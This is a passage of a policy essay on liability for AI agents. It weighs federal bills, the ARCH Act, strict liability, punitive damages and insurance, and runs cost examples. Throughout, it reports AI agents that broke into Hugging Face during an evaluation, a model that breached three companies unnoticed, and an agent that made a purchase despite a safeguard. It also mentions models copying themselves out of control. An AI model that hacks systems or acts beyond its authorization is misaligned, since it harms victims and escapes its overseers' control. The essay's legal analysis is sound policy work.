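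The comparison is a better argument for damages than for prison. A company that sells a defective toy usually just pays compensation. Federal product safety law does allow prison sentences, but only for knowing and willful violations. In 2023 a jury convicted two California executives who had known for months that their company's dehumidifiers could catch fire but delayed telling regulators. Each later received a prison sentence of more than three years. The developer provision of the AI Agent Accountability Act, at least as the published summaries describe it, could apply to a company that never noticed a danger.

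Murphy argues that because hacking is a crime, someone must answer for it even when software does the hacking. The hospital's computers are down whether a teenager or a debt collector's agent broke in. But a break-in that nobody intended is generally not a crime under the CFAA, so Murphy's premise assumes the change that the bill would have to make. Ohm put the point more carefully when he told senators that hacking law's intent standard was meant for human perpetrators. An engineer who starts an agent knowing that it may well break into a hospital has made a culpable choice, even if the engineer doesn't intend the break-in.

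The sponsors also want executives to face personal punishment. In a press release distributed by Targeted News Service, Murphy promised to make developers "Prioritize Safety or Face Prison Time". A company pays fines and damages with its shareholders' money, and an executive who skipped a safety test to meet a release date may have earned a bonus for meeting it, but a prison sentence would punish the executive directly. According to Law360, senators of both parties argued that civil and criminal liability together would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by their agents. This argument works only if executives control the decisions that lead to a break-in. After the alert of June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. Threatening the chief executive with prison would have helped only if it had led the company to give those staff stricter instructions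 beforehand.

### How long courts take

One argument for a federal statute is that courts may respond slowly to AI because judges can decide only the cases and facts before them. Arnold (2023) gave this warning about courts in *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the Senate on behalf of LawAI. The history of earlier technologies gives it some support.

Americans had been buying cars for about twenty years when New York's highest court ruled for Donald MacPherson against Buick in 1916. The highest court in Massachusetts did not accept the same principle until 1946, so for thirty years a person injured by a carelessly made product could have a good claim against the manufacturer in New York but a poor one in Boston.

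The delay was longer with asbestos. A 1930 report for the British government found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos workers its investigators examined. In 1973, a federal appeals court held American manufacturers strictly liable for failing to warn the workers who handled their products. The plaintiff, Texas insulation worker Clarence Borel, had died before the case reached that court.

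Data theft is the closest comparison. In February 2005 ChoicePoint, which traded in personal records, began telling about 145,000 people that it had sold their details to criminals posing as legitimate businesses. Victims of data theft filed many lawsuits over the next decade, but Pennsylvania's Supreme Court did not recognize an employer's duty to protect its employees' data until 2018.

AI has changed much faster than that. In November 2023, Arnold wrote of agentic behavior that "today's systems have not displayed such qualities". Thirty-two months later, about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, in July 2026. According to 葉, Daniel Kokotajlo told senators there was a 50 percent chance of automating AI research by the end of 2028. The Pennsylvania case took more than four years from the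 data theft to a ruling on whether the employees could sue. At that speed, a similar preliminary ruling on the Hugging Face attack would come in late 2030.

These comparisons exaggerate the problem somewhat. Asbestos disease takes decades to develop, and manufacturers hid what they knew, whereas Hugging Face published its first account of the attack within days. The release dates of new models are a poor measure of how quickly the law goes out of date. The 1916 ruling concerned a wooden wheel, but courts readily applied it to steel ones, and a ruling that OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty of care would apply equally to the next model. Courts can also move quickly. Robert Morris released his program in November 1988, and by March 1991 the appeals court had settled what intent the CFAA required. Seven months after Megan Garcia sued, she had a ruling on whether a chatbot app could be a product.

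Legislatures take time too. Axios notes that a European directive will make it easier from December to claim compensation for defective software. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022, so it will have taken more than four years to come into operation, about as long as the Pennsylvania case. Members of Congress can introduce a bill quickly, but passing one takes longer. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, reports that Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on July 21, the day OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. He already had a draft from June. (Despite its name, this is a separate bill, and its full title refers to access and "nondiscriminatory transfer" rather than liability.) The AI LEAD Act, which Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, has still not become law. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm sues AI companies, told Axios that "there is complete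 political gridlock in Washington" and that firms like his can do some of the enforcing in the meantime. Clarkson has an interest in saying so, but he is right that there is gridlock.

Judges would still have to interpret a federal statute, and the CFAA shows that settling what a law means can take decades. In 1986 Congress made it an offense in some circumstances to "exceed authorized access" to a computer. Courts disagreed for years about whether this covered people who were allowed to use a database but used it for a forbidden purpose. The Supreme Court didn't answer the question until 2021, when it ruled that a police officer who had looked up a license plate for money had not violated the CFAA. Courts could easily disagree as much about "reasonable safeguards" and "capable of hacking."

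Companies may also change their behavior long before the law is settled. Character Technologies announced in October 2025 that it would stop minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. No appeals court had ruled in Garcia's case, which the company settled three months later. But the announcement came a day after Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, so the prospect of a statute may also have contributed. The settlement ended the case most likely to produce an appellate ruling. A company that expects to lose has good reason to settle, which leaves the next plaintiff with the same uncertainty.

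The argument from delay is therefore only moderately persuasive for civil claims, where courts can act and have started to. It is much stronger for criminal law, because federal judges cannot create an offense of recklessly causing a break-in, so waiting for them achieves nothing. State legislatures could create one, but an agent run in California may attack a New York company's servers in Virginia, and federal investigators and prosecutors are better placed to handle such a case.

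### Different results in different states

Resistbot's *Pass Federal AI Liability Law to Hold Companies Accountable for AI Hacks*, an online petition from August 2026, warns against letting "a patchwork of state laws" become the only source of accountability. Differences between those laws can decide who wins a lawsuit.

How much a company can recover for harm done by an AI agent can depend on which state's law applies. OpenAI's agents, for example, used leaked credentials to get into Hugging Face. Suppose Hugging Face sues for negligence over $1 million in losses, the court allows claims for losses of this kind, and the jury finds Hugging Face 10 percent at fault for the leak. It would recover $900,000 under California law but nothing under Virginia law, which still bars a negligence claim by anyone whose own carelessness contributed to the harm. It would also recover $900,000 under Texas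 law, but would get nothing there if its share of the fault were more than half. It isn't obvious which state's law would apply, because OpenAI is based in California and Hugging Face in New York, the servers could be in a third state, and state courts use different methods to decide. A business with $200,000 in repair bills might reasonably decide not to spend money finding out which law applies.

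Companies that build and run agents also cannot easily estimate what a break-in would cost them, and neither can their insurers. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability coverage. If a debt-collection firm's insurer adopts them, the firm could have no cover for the hospital's claim. Unclear law is probably only part of the reason for the exclusions, since insurers also lack data on how often agents cause losses.

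A federal statute could reduce this uncertainty, but the AI Agent Accountability Act would not reduce it much. Neither published summary mentions replacing state tort law. If the bill leaves that law in place, companies would face a federal claim in addition to fifty sets of state rules, and state attorneys general could also bring cases. Arnold asked Congress to preserve state claims expressly, so LawAI's case for federal action does not depend on uniformity. The bill's central phrase is vague, so juries in Dallas and Seattle could disagree about whether the same safeguards were reasonable, just as they could under state negligence law. If the bill lets victims sue, they would gain more than companies, because they would have the same federal claim everywhere and state limits on recovery for purely financial losses would not block it.

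A uniform federal rule also carries a risk, because any mistake in it applies in every state. No state court can repair the CFAA's ban on negligent-design claims, for example. Arnold gives the example of a federal law that punishes developers when thieves steal their models but leaves them free to publish those models. Some developers might publish to avoid the risk of punishment, since nobody can steal what is already public. If a single state made that mistake, the other forty-nine could see the result and avoid it. This advantage of state law is smaller for AI agents than for most products, because the largest developers are concentrated in California and the first important rulings will probably come from there.

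### Weak deterrence and the wrong defendant

LawAI's more substantial argument is that existing law gives the wrong people the wrong incentives. Arnold accepts that existing law will work well in some respects, but describes three situations in which it may not.

Existing law may not hold developers liable when someone deliberately misuses an AI agent. The threat of prison evidently does not deter a criminal who uses an agent to attack a water utility. The developer can do more to prevent the attack, by testing what its model can do and making the safeguards hard to remove. But a court may decide that the criminal's independent choice was the real cause of the damage and excuse the developer. The utility could then sue only the criminal, whom it may never find and who probably could not pay.

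Another argument for a statute concerns capabilities that nobody expected. Negligence law covers only foreseeable harm, so a developer could escape liability by showing that its model had suddenly acquired a new ability. This worry made more sense in 2023 than it does now. After the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, no large laboratory could plausibly tell a jury that it didn't know an agent might break into a computer. The problem could return with a different kind of harm, for example if agents began manipulating a market in a way that nobody had seen before.

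Arnold's remaining concern is the order in which victims sue. The company that put the agent to work is likely to be sued first because it is closest to the harm. In the hospital example, that company is the debt-collection firm, which is smaller than the laboratory and knows much less about the model. The laboratory may also have used its bargaining power to add a contract clause requiring the firm to cover any damages the laboratory has to pay. The firm could go bankrupt over a fault that only the laboratory could have corrected, while the laboratory would have little reason to correct it. Arnold recommends limiting such clauses and letting a victim collect the full amount from any responsible company, with the companies dividing the cost among themselves.

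The AI Agent Accountability Act would address some of these problems. According to the published summaries, a developer would be liable for failing to use reasonable safeguards against hacking, which leaves less room to argue that the criminal's choice broke the chain of causation. If the operator provision requires recklessness, the bill would also be more lenient toward a small operator than toward a developer, which matches Arnold's view of who is best able to prevent harm. But the phrase "should have known" would still let developers argue that a capability was unexpected, and the summaries mention no limits on contracts that shift the cost.

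Ryan Calo, who expects courts to apply negligence law, disagrees that existing law will deter too little. He told Axios that it can still push AI companies toward stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. More than a dozen state attorneys general have applied this kind of pressure by asking OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident. The amount a company must expect to pay before it takes more care can partly be calculated, and supporters of strict liability rely on such calculations more than Hawley and Murphy do.

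All these arguments also depend on somebody discovering the harm and whose agent caused it. The Resistbot petition cites an internal review in which Anthropic found, months after the event, that its model had breached three companies. A victim that never learns whose agent was in its servers cannot sue, whatever the standard of fault. At the hearing, Senator Ruben Gallego noted that companies have no duty to report rogue models, and Arnold had asked Congress in 2023 for duties to monitor and report harm. The published summaries of the bill mention neither monitoring nor reporting. This is a serious omission, because the bill could discourage companies from disclosing incidents voluntarily. Much of the evidence in the lawsuits against OpenAI comes from a report that OpenAI chose to publish. A company whose executives might go to prison would have its lawyers read such a report first, and might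 decide not to publish it. A liability statute would deter more if Congress combined it with mandatory reporting.

### Condemnation and the choice of recklessness

Hawley and Murphy's best reason for proposing new crimes as well as a right to damages is that a conviction expresses disapproval in a way that a payment does not. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment differs from a penalty such as a parking ticket because it conveys the community's resentment and disapproval. Damages can look like the price of an activity. If OpenAI paid Hugging Face's repair bills in full and then ran its next evaluation the same way, it would have met its civil liability on that claim, but many people would still think it had behaved badly.

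Prosecutors often give up the condemnation that comes with a conviction in exchange for money. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to deceive regulators about the 737 MAX, after two crashes that killed 346 people. The department agreed to postpone the prosecution in return for $2.5 billion. The criminal penalty was $244 million of that, and most of the rest was compensation to airlines. The case ended in 2025 without a conviction. A new hacking offense could lead to similar agreements with AI companies. These could still be useful, since prosecutors can require a company to change how it tests its agents, but a court can order that in a civil case too.

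The argument from condemnation also depends on convicting people who deserve it, which is a reason to require recklessness. People blame an engineer who saw that an agent might shut down a hospital and ran it anyway much more than one who never thought of that risk, and they hardly blame one who took every precaution. American criminal law broadly agrees. Under the Model Penal Code, if a statute does not specify a mental state, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness. In 2015 the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for threatening posts on Facebook because the trial judge had let the jury convict him on what amounted to a negligence standard. Congress can choose negligence if it does so clearly, but doing so weakens its claim that a conviction marks serious wrongdoing. Hawley's phrase "reckless design" is easier to defend as a basis for prison than the developer provision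 in the published summaries.

None of the other arguments for a federal statute favors recklessness in particular as the standard. Delay and unpredictability are reasons for Congress to write a clear rule soon, but a law that gave AI companies complete immunity, or made them liable for all the harm they cause, would also be quick and predictable. The argument from weak deterrence counts against recklessness, because state law already lets victims sue for ordinary carelessness, which is easier to prove than that an engineer consciously ignored a risk. A federal recklessness claim would still help a company like Hugging Face, because it could cover repair bills that the economic loss rule might exclude. It would do little for a patient injured by a careless operator, because the patient can already sue for negligence.

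The deterrence argument leads Arnold to recommend strict liability. LawAI wanted developers and some operators to be strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure, and wanted strict liability to apply when a model copies itself out of its developer's control, alters itself or pursues goals of its own. It called "The model did it" an "untenable defense" and asked Congress to hold a responsible person or company accountable where a requirement of intent would otherwise prevent this. Hawley and Murphy also see the intent requirement as the obstacle, but they would replace it with a lower level of fault, while LawAI would not require fault at all for these harms.

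The two positions are compatible if Congress separates compensation from punishment. It could reserve prison for people who were at least reckless and let victims recover money without proving recklessness. Ohm came close to proposing this, since he saw a place for criminal law alongside strict liability. Hawley and Murphy have instead put civil and criminal liability into the same provisions, at least in the published summaries. That makes the standard hard to set, because a test strict enough to justify prison will leave some victims without a remedy, while one loose enough to compensate them will threaten people with prison for ordinary mistakes.

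### Supporters outside Congress

No company, trade association or advocacy group appears to have endorsed the AI Agent Accountability Act by name. The Resistbot petition, which had about 2,450 signatures, was started by an individual on August 6, eight weeks before the bill appeared. It also proposes a different rule, under which a company would be responsible whenever its AI system does something that "a human could be prosecuted for", without proof that any employee was reckless.

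The AI LEAD Act has more organized support, including from trial lawyers, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's announcement of the bill quotes the Social Media Victims Law Center. These groups represent people who sue, so they prefer a bill about damages. Outside Congress, the people most eager for a new federal law, including Ohm, mostly want one in which liability depends less on fault than it does in Hawley and Murphy's bill.

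## The view that liability should not depend on fault

Ohm, LawAI and the Future of Life Institute would make AI companies pay for some kinds of harm even if nobody at the company was careless. They doubt that courts can tell how much care was reasonable in building a frontier model, and they point out that even a careful developer puts strangers at risk.

### Why a fault standard may ask too little

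In a negligence suit, the victim usually has to name something the company should have done. That is fairly easy for OpenAI's July evaluation, because the company could have kept the tests switched off. It would be much harder if the debt-collection firm's agent broke into the hospital because of how the laboratory had rewarded it during training. The hospital would need an expert to testify that different training would have produced a safer agent, and the laboratory would bring its own expert to say that nobody knew this at the time. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI laboratories disclose too little about their safety measures and testing for outsiders to verify safety claims or assign liability.

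Courts also tend to examine whether a company took particular precautions, not whether it should have carried on the activity at all. A judge might find that a laboratory should have monitored a test, but is very unlikely to find that it should have spent another year on research before training the model. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care has no reason to do less of a dangerous activity, because it pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. Strict liability gives it a reason by making it pay for those accidents too.

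With AI agents, such accidents may be common. In February 2025, OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs, despite a safeguard OpenAI had built to make it ask before buying anything. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, uses this case to argue that agents can do harm even when their design isn't grossly negligent.

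Strict liability already applies to blasting and a few other activities that courts call abnormally dangerous. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of a neighbor's pet tiger biting off a person's hand. Under the American Law Institute's test, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use.

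Frontier AI fits this test imperfectly. Few companies train the largest models, but many people use them, and a court could treat either training or use as the activity. Hugging Face's losses were also mostly financial, not physical. In 1990, Judge Richard Posner refused to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a toxic chemical it had shipped, which leaked from a railroad tank car near Chicago. He reasoned that ordinary care can prevent leaks, so negligence law was adequate. OpenAI could make the same argument about a flawed test environment. A court might be more willing to apply strict liability to a narrower activity, such as running agents instructed to find and exploit weaknesses in software.

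### Ohm's proposal and the ARCH Act

Legislators could settle the matter by statute. According to LaCasse, Ohm's proposed strict liability for death and serious injury would apply to both developers and deployers. If a patient died because the hospital had to cancel surgery, the family could recover from the laboratory or the debt-collection firm without proving that either was careless, though they would still have to prove that the delay caused the death. The hospital's lost revenue would qualify only if a court counted it as damage to critical infrastructure, which Ohm's proposal also covers. Excluding most financial losses limits the number of claims, because such losses can spread to thousands of businesses, while injuries usually affect fewer people.

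The Future of Life Institute would make liability without fault depend on the size of the disaster. It published a model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act (Tsalidis, 2026), on July 24, three days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill declares that developing, training and releasing frontier models is abnormally dangerous, so a court would not have to apply the American Law Institute's test.

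Developers would be strictly liable for a "catastrophic harm", which means at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage within a year. The attack on Hugging Face would have fallen far short of these thresholds, and the hospital outage would qualify only if a court regarded the hospital as critical infrastructure and the disruption as significant. But deaths and injuries from separate events count together if one developer's models caused them within twelve months. A developer whose models caused a hundred unrelated deaths in a year could therefore be strictly liable.

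The bill covers only companies that have conducted or directed a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations) and that control a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm. The threshold is in brackets, so a legislature could change it. Parent companies count as developers if they exercise day-to-day managerial control, which would make it harder for a laboratory to avoid liability by putting its riskiest tests in a subsidiary with no money. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim could collect the full amount from any one of them, which could then recover a share from the others.

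The bill would exempt operators, resellers, cloud providers, toolmakers, end users and accredited universities, unless they share management with the developer. The debt-collection firm would owe nothing under it, but the hospital could still sue the firm for negligence, because the bill leaves all other claims in place. Contracts could not require an exempt company to cover the developer's damages, and terms of service could not require victims to go to arbitration. Victims would have six years to sue from when they discovered the injury or should have discovered it. State attorneys general could also seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, or more in cases involving critical infrastructure. A developer could not defend itself by saying that its model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

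For five years after releasing a model's weights, a developer would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model or of models that others derive from it. The bill needs clearer drafting, because its general rule makes developers liable for *all* catastrophic harm from a frontier model, with no time limit and no mention of foreseeability. A victim harmed in the sixth year could argue that the general rule still applies, and the developer would reply that the open-weight rule replaces it. The open-weight rule and the exemptions also refer to a "high-capability AI model", which the bill never defines.

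### A worked example

Hypothetical numbers make the case for strict liability easier to assess. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $2 billion of damage to strangers, which is an expected loss of $20 million a year. A safeguard that costs $8 million a year would halve the chance, preventing $10 million of expected damage a year, so society would be better off if the developer bought it. A developer that considers only its own costs will compare what it expects to pay with and without the safeguard.

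| Rule | Expected yearly cost without the safeguard | Expected yearly cost with it, including its price | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, developer can pay in full | $20 million | $18 million | Yes |
| Recklessness, proved in 30 percent of cases | $6 million | $8 million | No |
| Negligence, proved in every case | $20 million | $8 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, developer can pay at most $500 million | $5 million | $10.5 million | No |

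Under strict liability, the developer pays for any accident, so the $8 million safeguard saves it $10 million in expected damages. Under the recklessness rule, a developer that omits the safeguard has only a 30 percent chance of having to pay after an accident, because liability depends on proving what its engineers were thinking. Its expected liability is therefore 30 percent of $20 million, or $6 million. Buying the safeguard would eliminate that liability but cost $8 million, so the developer does better by omitting it.

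Negligence liability encourages precautions better than its critics sometimes suggest. Under Judge Hand's formula, a developer is careless if it omits an $8 million safeguard that would prevent $10 million of expected harm. Because a careless developer pays the full $2 billion and a careful one pays nothing, the rule can work even if courts miss some omissions. The developer will buy the safeguard if victims can prove negligence more than 40 percent of the time. Nobody knows whether victims of frontier AI could prove it that often, and the rate probably differs between a safeguard that every engineer knows about and one that requires new research.

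Strict liability has a clearer advantage with the risk that remains. Even with the safeguard, the agent causes $10 million of expected damage a year. If it earns the developer $6 million a year after the cost of the safeguard, running it makes society $4 million a year worse off. Under negligence the developer would run it anyway, since strangers bear the remaining risk. Under strict liability it would withdraw the agent or look for a better safeguard, including one that no court would have thought to require.

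But strict liability depends more than negligence does on victims finding out whose agent attacked them. If they could trace only 70 percent of attacks, the safeguard would save a strictly liable developer $7 million, too little to justify buying it. Under a negligence rule that courts applied perfectly, omitting it would still cost the developer $14 million. Supporters of strict liability therefore have more reason than supporters of a fault standard to want mandatory incident reporting.

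### Developers that cannot pay

The last row of the table shows a problem that no choice of fault standard can solve. A developer with $500 million loses at most $500 million, whether the accident costs $2 billion or $200 billion. Halving a 1 percent chance of that loss is worth only $2.5 million a year to the developer, and the safeguard costs $8 million. In this example, strict liability makes the safeguard worth buying only for a developer with at least $1.6 billion to lose. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay what a court orders. Such a developer takes too little care and then cannot compensate its victims.

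An article in Lawfare argues that no AI company could probably cover by itself a disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage. This is more obvious for a young company than for Google, whose parent made about $100 billion in profit in 2024. But some conceivable disasters are beyond any company's means. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025), and an AI system could help someone spread a worse virus.

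The ARCH Act does little to ensure that developers can pay for the harm they cause. It applies to the largest disasters, which developers are least able to pay for, but it does not require them to carry insurance or hold money in reserve. Making developers jointly liable helps only if more than one contributed to the model.

The Lawfare article proposes sharing the unpaid part of the damages among frontier companies. If four companies with $500 million each shared the $2 billion, victims would be paid in full. The company deciding whether to buy the safeguard would still save only $2.5 million by doing so, but the other three would save $7.5 million between them, so they would have a strong reason to insist on it. The American nuclear industry shares liability in a somewhat similar way. Each plant must carry about $500 million in private insurance, and after a larger accident the owners of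 every reactor contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. For AI companies, sharing liability would raise a competition concern, because they would need to inspect each other's safety work and agree on minimum standards. Hawley objects to letting them coordinate.

### Punitive damages for harm nobody can compensate

Gabriel Weil has the most developed answer to the problem of defendants who cannot pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI would come from disasters too large to compensate. Such a disaster may leave no solvent defendant and perhaps no working court. Weil therefore wants courts to charge companies for that risk in advance, by adding punitive damages when a company causes a smaller harm that came close to being a much larger one.

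Suppose the weakness that creates the 1 percent chance of disaster also creates a 10 percent chance each year of a smaller break-in that does $5 million of damage, and that the safeguard halves both chances. The developer can pay only $500 million of the $2 billion, which leaves $1.5 billion uncollectable. At a 1 percent chance, that is $15 million a year in expected harm that the developer ignores. The smaller break-in happens once in ten years on average, so a court would cover that harm by adding $150 million in punitive damages each time, which the developer could afford. The safeguard would then save the developer $2.5 million a year on the disaster and $7.75 million on the smaller break-ins, a total of $10.25 million, so the developer would buy it.

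Courts could not easily do this today. Most states allow punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or something similar, so plaintiffs would again have to prove what engineers knew. The US Constitution also limits the size of these awards. In 2003 the Supreme Court overturned a punitive award of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. The award in the example is thirty times the compensation. The Court had upheld a much higher ratio in 1993, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim far more. But in 2007 it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people who are not in the lawsuit. Under Weil's proposal, a company would pay mainly for what might have happened to other people. A legislature might avoid some of these objections by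 calling the payment a civil penalty and giving it to the state.

Developers could also learn to prevent the small accidents without preventing the large one. In the example, a cheap filter that stopped every $5 million break-in would save the developer $15.5 million a year, even if the chance of disaster stayed at 1 percent. Weil accepts this criticism in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and replies that the award should depend heavily on how far preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. This is right in principle, but a jury would have to estimate that reduction from a handful of incidents. The chance of the disaster itself would be even harder to estimate, and any error would change the award proportionally. If the true chance were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the correct award would be $15 million.

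In a post for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Weil concedes that punitive damages cannot deal with an uninsurable risk that is unlikely to cause a smaller accident first, and that a laboratory would not be liable if its progress led rivals to hurry and take less care. Even so, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) rejects the view of three other writers that tort law should mainly fill gaps until regulators take over. A liability rule doesn't require officials to know in advance which safeguards work. But the risks that Weil concedes liability cannot address include some of the worst, so it is hard to see how liability could manage frontier AI without much help from regulation.

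### Compulsory insurance and what insurers cover now

Another remedy is to make developers buy insurance. If the developer in the example had to insure against the full $2 billion, an insurer would have to charge at least $20 million a year without the safeguard but only about $10 million with it. The developer would buy the safeguard to get the lower premium, and victims would be sure of payment. This incentive works only if the insurer can check that the safeguard exists and works as promised. If every developer paid the same premium, insurance would protect careless companies from the consequences of an accident.

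*Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a report on LawAI's website, recommends strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI. It suggests lighter rules for technologies that prove safer, such as future self-driving cars. Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to the announcement of a February 2026 talk at Harvard College.

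Insurers are not ready to sell cover on that scale, and many are withdrawing the cover that businesses already have. Until recently, most policies neither explicitly included nor excluded AI, which insurance lawyers call "silent AI". Trout, Koyejo and colleagues estimate in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that as of March more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in such policies. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which certifies and insures AI agents and would gain from a larger market, but the coauthors include employees of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

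The optional exclusions Verisk introduced in January come in three versions (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), it defines generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including code. Agents built on language models would almost certainly fit that definition. General liability policies often exclude lost data anyway, so the exclusion matters most for physical injuries, the harm for which Ohm wants strict liability. A small operator whose policy contains the exclusion is more likely to be unable to pay damages when someone is hurt.

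W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed exclusions of their own, and Trout and colleagues report that state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of such forms. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) counted 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August and reported that no insurer whose policies state regulators supervise offered replacement coverage. Businesses may not have noticed these exclusions. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells underwriters evidence about AI risk, said in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies.

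Cyber insurance is more promising, especially for victims. A company like Hugging Face can claim its repair costs from its cyber insurer without suing anyone, and the insurer can then sue the developer in its place. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reported in August that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policy wording, partly because an autonomous AI system may not fit a policy's definition of an attacker. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurer Armilla, said cyber policies will "absolutely" cover some losses from agents, according to Cyber Daily's *Cyber insurers change policies to cover rogue AI agents* (2026). The harder cases are those with no conventional attacker and perhaps no stolen credentials, as when an agent misuses access its owner gave it. Beazley added a clause in September to clarify how its cyber product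 treats AI-related attacks, according to Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026).

Other insurers are adding explicit cover for AI. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that CFC has written AI into its cyber and professional liability policies. Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL sell policies for specific AI failures, such as false output or poor performance. According to Trout and colleagues, the highest limits on stand-alone AI policies are $50 million, or 2.5 percent of the loss in the worked example. Adding that much cover to the developer's $500 million would raise the safeguard's value to the developer from $2.5 million to $2.75 million a year.

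### Objections

Strict liability can make a developer pay for damage from someone else's crime. Under the ARCH Act, if a criminal used an agent to shut down a state's power grid, the developer would owe the full damages no matter how well it had guarded against misuse. LawAI argues that the developer is better placed than the criminal to prevent the attack and to pay for it. LawAI would apply strict liability to attacks on infrastructure and to harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it notes that Congress has already created strict liability for releases of hazardous substances.

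That reply is convincing when the developer could have made the attack less likely. It is weaker when the criminal could easily have used another company's model, because liability would raise the developer's costs without preventing much harm. Congress took the opposite approach with guns in 2005, when it barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over crimes that other people commit with their products. Insurers also struggle to price criminal misuse, as Trout and colleagues acknowledge, so this part of strict liability would be the hardest to insure. A narrower rule could cover what an agent does on its own initiative, as happened at Hugging Face, and leave deliberate misuse to negligence law.

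A second concern is that small companies cannot afford a large judgment or a team of lawyers. The ARCH Act avoids most of this problem by exempting anyone below its computing threshold. Ohm's proposal, as LaCasse describes it, has no such exemption, so liability for a death it had no practical way to prevent could ruin a small operator. The AI LEAD Act's strict liability provision has no size threshold either, though it requires a defect. Exempting small developers also has drawbacks, because they are the most likely to be unable to pay damages and a model below the threshold can still break into a hospital's computer systems.

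Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, fix a weakness and charge customers enough to cover the risk. A company that publishes the weights can do none of this afterward, yet the ARCH Act would expose it to liability for at least five years for what strangers do with the model. Some developers would stop publishing. Supporters may think that is the right result for a model that could cause a catastrophe, because nobody can reverse the release and careful conduct cannot remove the risk. But the public would also lose the benefits of open models, which developers often release for free. How much any of these rules would reduce innovation is a separate empirical question.

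The most serious practical objection is that insurers may be unwilling to cover the risk. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry research group, points to very large possible losses, high average losses, and customers who know more about their own risk than insurers do. Trout and colleagues add that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so one defect could produce thousands of claims at once. They think private insurers could, with difficulty, cover disasters costing the low tens of billions of dollars, but that governments would have to provide most of the cover for anything much larger.

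If Congress required insurance that no company sold, it would in effect ban the activity. Some supporters of strict liability would accept that, because they think a company should not take risks with strangers' lives that no insurer will share at any price. But insurers can refuse coverage because they lack data, even when the danger is modest. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, they withdrew terrorism coverage so abruptly that construction projects stopped until the government intervened.

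Haykel discusses paying victims from a no-fault fund instead. The United States has used one for vaccine injuries since the 1980s, funded by a tax on each dose. A fund for AI agents could pay the hospital within months, even if nobody learned whose agent was responsible. But it would do nothing for safety if every developer paid the same levy, because the developer in the example would owe the same amount with or without the $8 million safeguard. To make the safeguard worth buying, the fund would have to charge safer developers less, which would require its officials to judge how safe each developer was.

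## The view that liability should be limited

A developer that has to pay for all the harm its agent causes may withdraw an agent that does more good than harm. The agent in the earlier example causes $10 million of expected damage a year, even with its safeguard, and earns its developer $6 million. Under strict liability the developer would withdraw it, which is the right result if nobody else benefits. But if customers and the public gain another $30 million a year from the agent, withdrawing it makes society $26 million a year worse off. The developer could keep the agent running by charging customers more, but it cannot charge for a model it gives away or an idea that rivals copy. The benefits that developers cannot charge for can be very large. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators had captured only about 2 percent of the value of technological advances in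 the American economy since 1948.

This is the best economic argument for limiting liability, and it applies mainly to strict liability. In Washington, people who want to limit liability usually argue more broadly against any new liability.

### The cost of lawsuits

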